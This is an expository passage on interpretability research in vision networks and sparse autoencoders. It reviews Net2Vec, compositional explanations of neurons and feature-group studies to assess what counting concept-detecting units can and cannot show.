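Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how far real networks use such combinations. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and took their labelled images from Broden. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit and used the weighted sum to predict which pixels belong to the concept:

M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ × [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where the activation of unit k exceeds its Network Dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and pixels above 0.5 count as part of the concept. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and measured IoU on another. They also trained linear probes to tell whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image.

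To find out how many units were needed, they kept only those with the largest weights and trained again. In conv5, average IoU peaked at 16 units for objects, eight for parts and materials, and 128 for colours. Recognizing whether a concept was present took more units. Performance levelled off at about 15 for scenes and by 50 for most other types of concept.

The peak for objects is approximate because 8, 16 and 32 units were tested, but nothing in between. It is also an average, so some objects may need only one unit and others many more. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) nevertheless uses 16 units per concept for one of its baselines.

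Combining all the units in conv5 did at least as well as the best single unit at outlining 75.7% of concepts and at recognizing the presence of 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were either very small objects or concepts with few examples, for which the weights overfitted the training images. Of the 133 concepts whose presence the combination recognized less well than the best unit did, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. Combining units is therefore least reliable for rare objects, which are also the most likely to have a unit count of zero.

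Single units are still informative. For 82% of concepts in conv5, a unit's IoU correlated significantly with its weight in the combination, after negative weights were set to zero. The units that Network Dissection would match to an object therefore tend to be important parts of the combination. But for dogs and trains, even the best single unit had an IoU of zero on many pictures that showed them, often because its activation never exceeded the threshold.

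Net2Vec suggests that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units than supervised ones do, which could be another reason why Network Dissection found few object detectors in them. Combining units improved performance five- to sixfold in the self-supervised networks that Fong and Vedaldi tested, compared with two- to fourfold in the supervised ones. Some objects without a detector may therefore still be represented, although a large relative gain is also easier to achieve when single units perform poorly.

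Probes can also be misleading, because a probe that only classifies whether an object is present can rely on the rest of the scene. The weights for "pillow" and "bedroom" had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means they point in the same direction, so the pillow probe may largely have been recognizing bedrooms. Outlining the pillow is a stricter test because the probe has to locate it within the image.

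### Units that respond to several things

A unit can also be labeled as a detector for one object but respond to several. Unit 66 in conv5 of the ImageNet AlexNet responds to sheep, horses and cows, apparently to their torsos, but it can be counted as a detector for only one of them.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) looks for more accurate descriptions by joining Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT. A program starts with single labels, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, adds another label to each and repeats. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the average IoU of the best description rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms.

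For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 of this network "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula reaches an IoU of 0.17 and shows that the unit responds to sports fields, except football fields. Labeling it a bullring detector therefore counts it toward a rare object, although it mostly responds to other things.

The researchers inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. Some of these combinations had no simple name in Broden. For example, one unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three seemingly unrelated objects that all have vertical rails. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

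These additional responses can affect the network's answer. One unit that contributed to the category "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks didn't make this mistake, so the link between igloos and clean rooms seems to be specific to that network.

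### Apparent duplicates

With one-word labels, 15 units in the same ResNet-18 counted as pool table detectors and 10 as bed detectors. But with formulas of up to three terms, 97% of labels applied to only one unit. The most common formula, "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", applied to four units.

This suggests that many apparent duplicates differ, but the 97% figure probably exaggerates how much. The probe dataset has 1,105 concepts, which allow more than a billion three-term formulas, so two almost identical units can get different formulas because of small differences in their activations. A direct test would compare the ten bed units' responses to the same pictures to see whether they respond to the same beds.

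### Single features and groups in sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly to turn distributed codes into features that each represent one concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how often a single feature is enough to identify a class. They trained autoencoders on activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, for pictures from ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they ranked the features by how well each identified it alone, then combined the best ones by requiring all of them to be active. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and hit rate and is 1 for a perfect detector.

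For tench, a kind of fish, the best single feature in one autoencoder had an F1 of 0.446. Requiring five features to be active raised it to 0.768, because each additional feature excluded some pictures of other things. Requiring too many features can lower the score by excluding pictures of tench as well.

Whether one feature or several best matched a concept depended on the type of autoencoder. In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature is active whenever its score is above zero. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k features with the highest scores, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' scores. The 15 concepts tested were ten image classes and five levels of star rating for written reviews. Of these, 13 got their best ReLU score from several features. Across both types of autoencoder, however, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K feature.

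Whether an object has its own feature can therefore depend on the autoencoder even when the vision model stays the same. The test is limited, since Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart and the activations represent whole pictures. It also didn't allow weighted combinations like those in Net2Vec, which might have made groups more accurate.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left tench out of the autoencoder's training data, but combinations of features learned from the other classes could still partly detect it. An object that never appears in an autoencoder's training data can thus still be partly recognizable from the autoencoder's features. This doesn't show that the vision model, DINOv3, could represent tench without training on images of it, because DINOv3 may have learned from pictures of fish.

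Evidence from language models also supports looking at groups of features, at least for concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how autoencoders represent years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the features for years responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. The autoencoders spread these concepts over more features than the concepts' geometry required. If vision autoencoders similarly divide up an object's size or viewing angle, the number of features per object will partly depend on how finely they divide it.

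### What the counts support

A linear probe tests whether information about an object is present in a layer, and restricting the probe to a few units shows how widely that information is spread. Neither test shows that the network uses the information. Ablation can show this, but if the information is spread across a combination of units, the ablation has to remove the whole combination.

| Finding | What it supports | What remains unknown | Further test |
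|---|---|---|---|
| An object has many units | Several units match the object under the chosen measure and cut-off | Whether they are duplicates, detect the object reliably or affect the network's answer | Compare their responses to the same pictures, measure hits and false alarms, and ablate them together |
| An object has no units | No unit in this layer has the object as its label with this probe dataset and cut-off | Whether several units carry the information together, and whether the network uses it | Train a linear probe with enough examples, restrict it to fewer units, then ablate the combination |
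| Unit counts correlate with frequency across objects | More frequent objects tend to have more matching units in this network | Whether the layer encodes frequent objects better, and whether frequency causes the difference | Probe common and rare objects with equal numbers of examples, and retrain after changing only an object's frequency |
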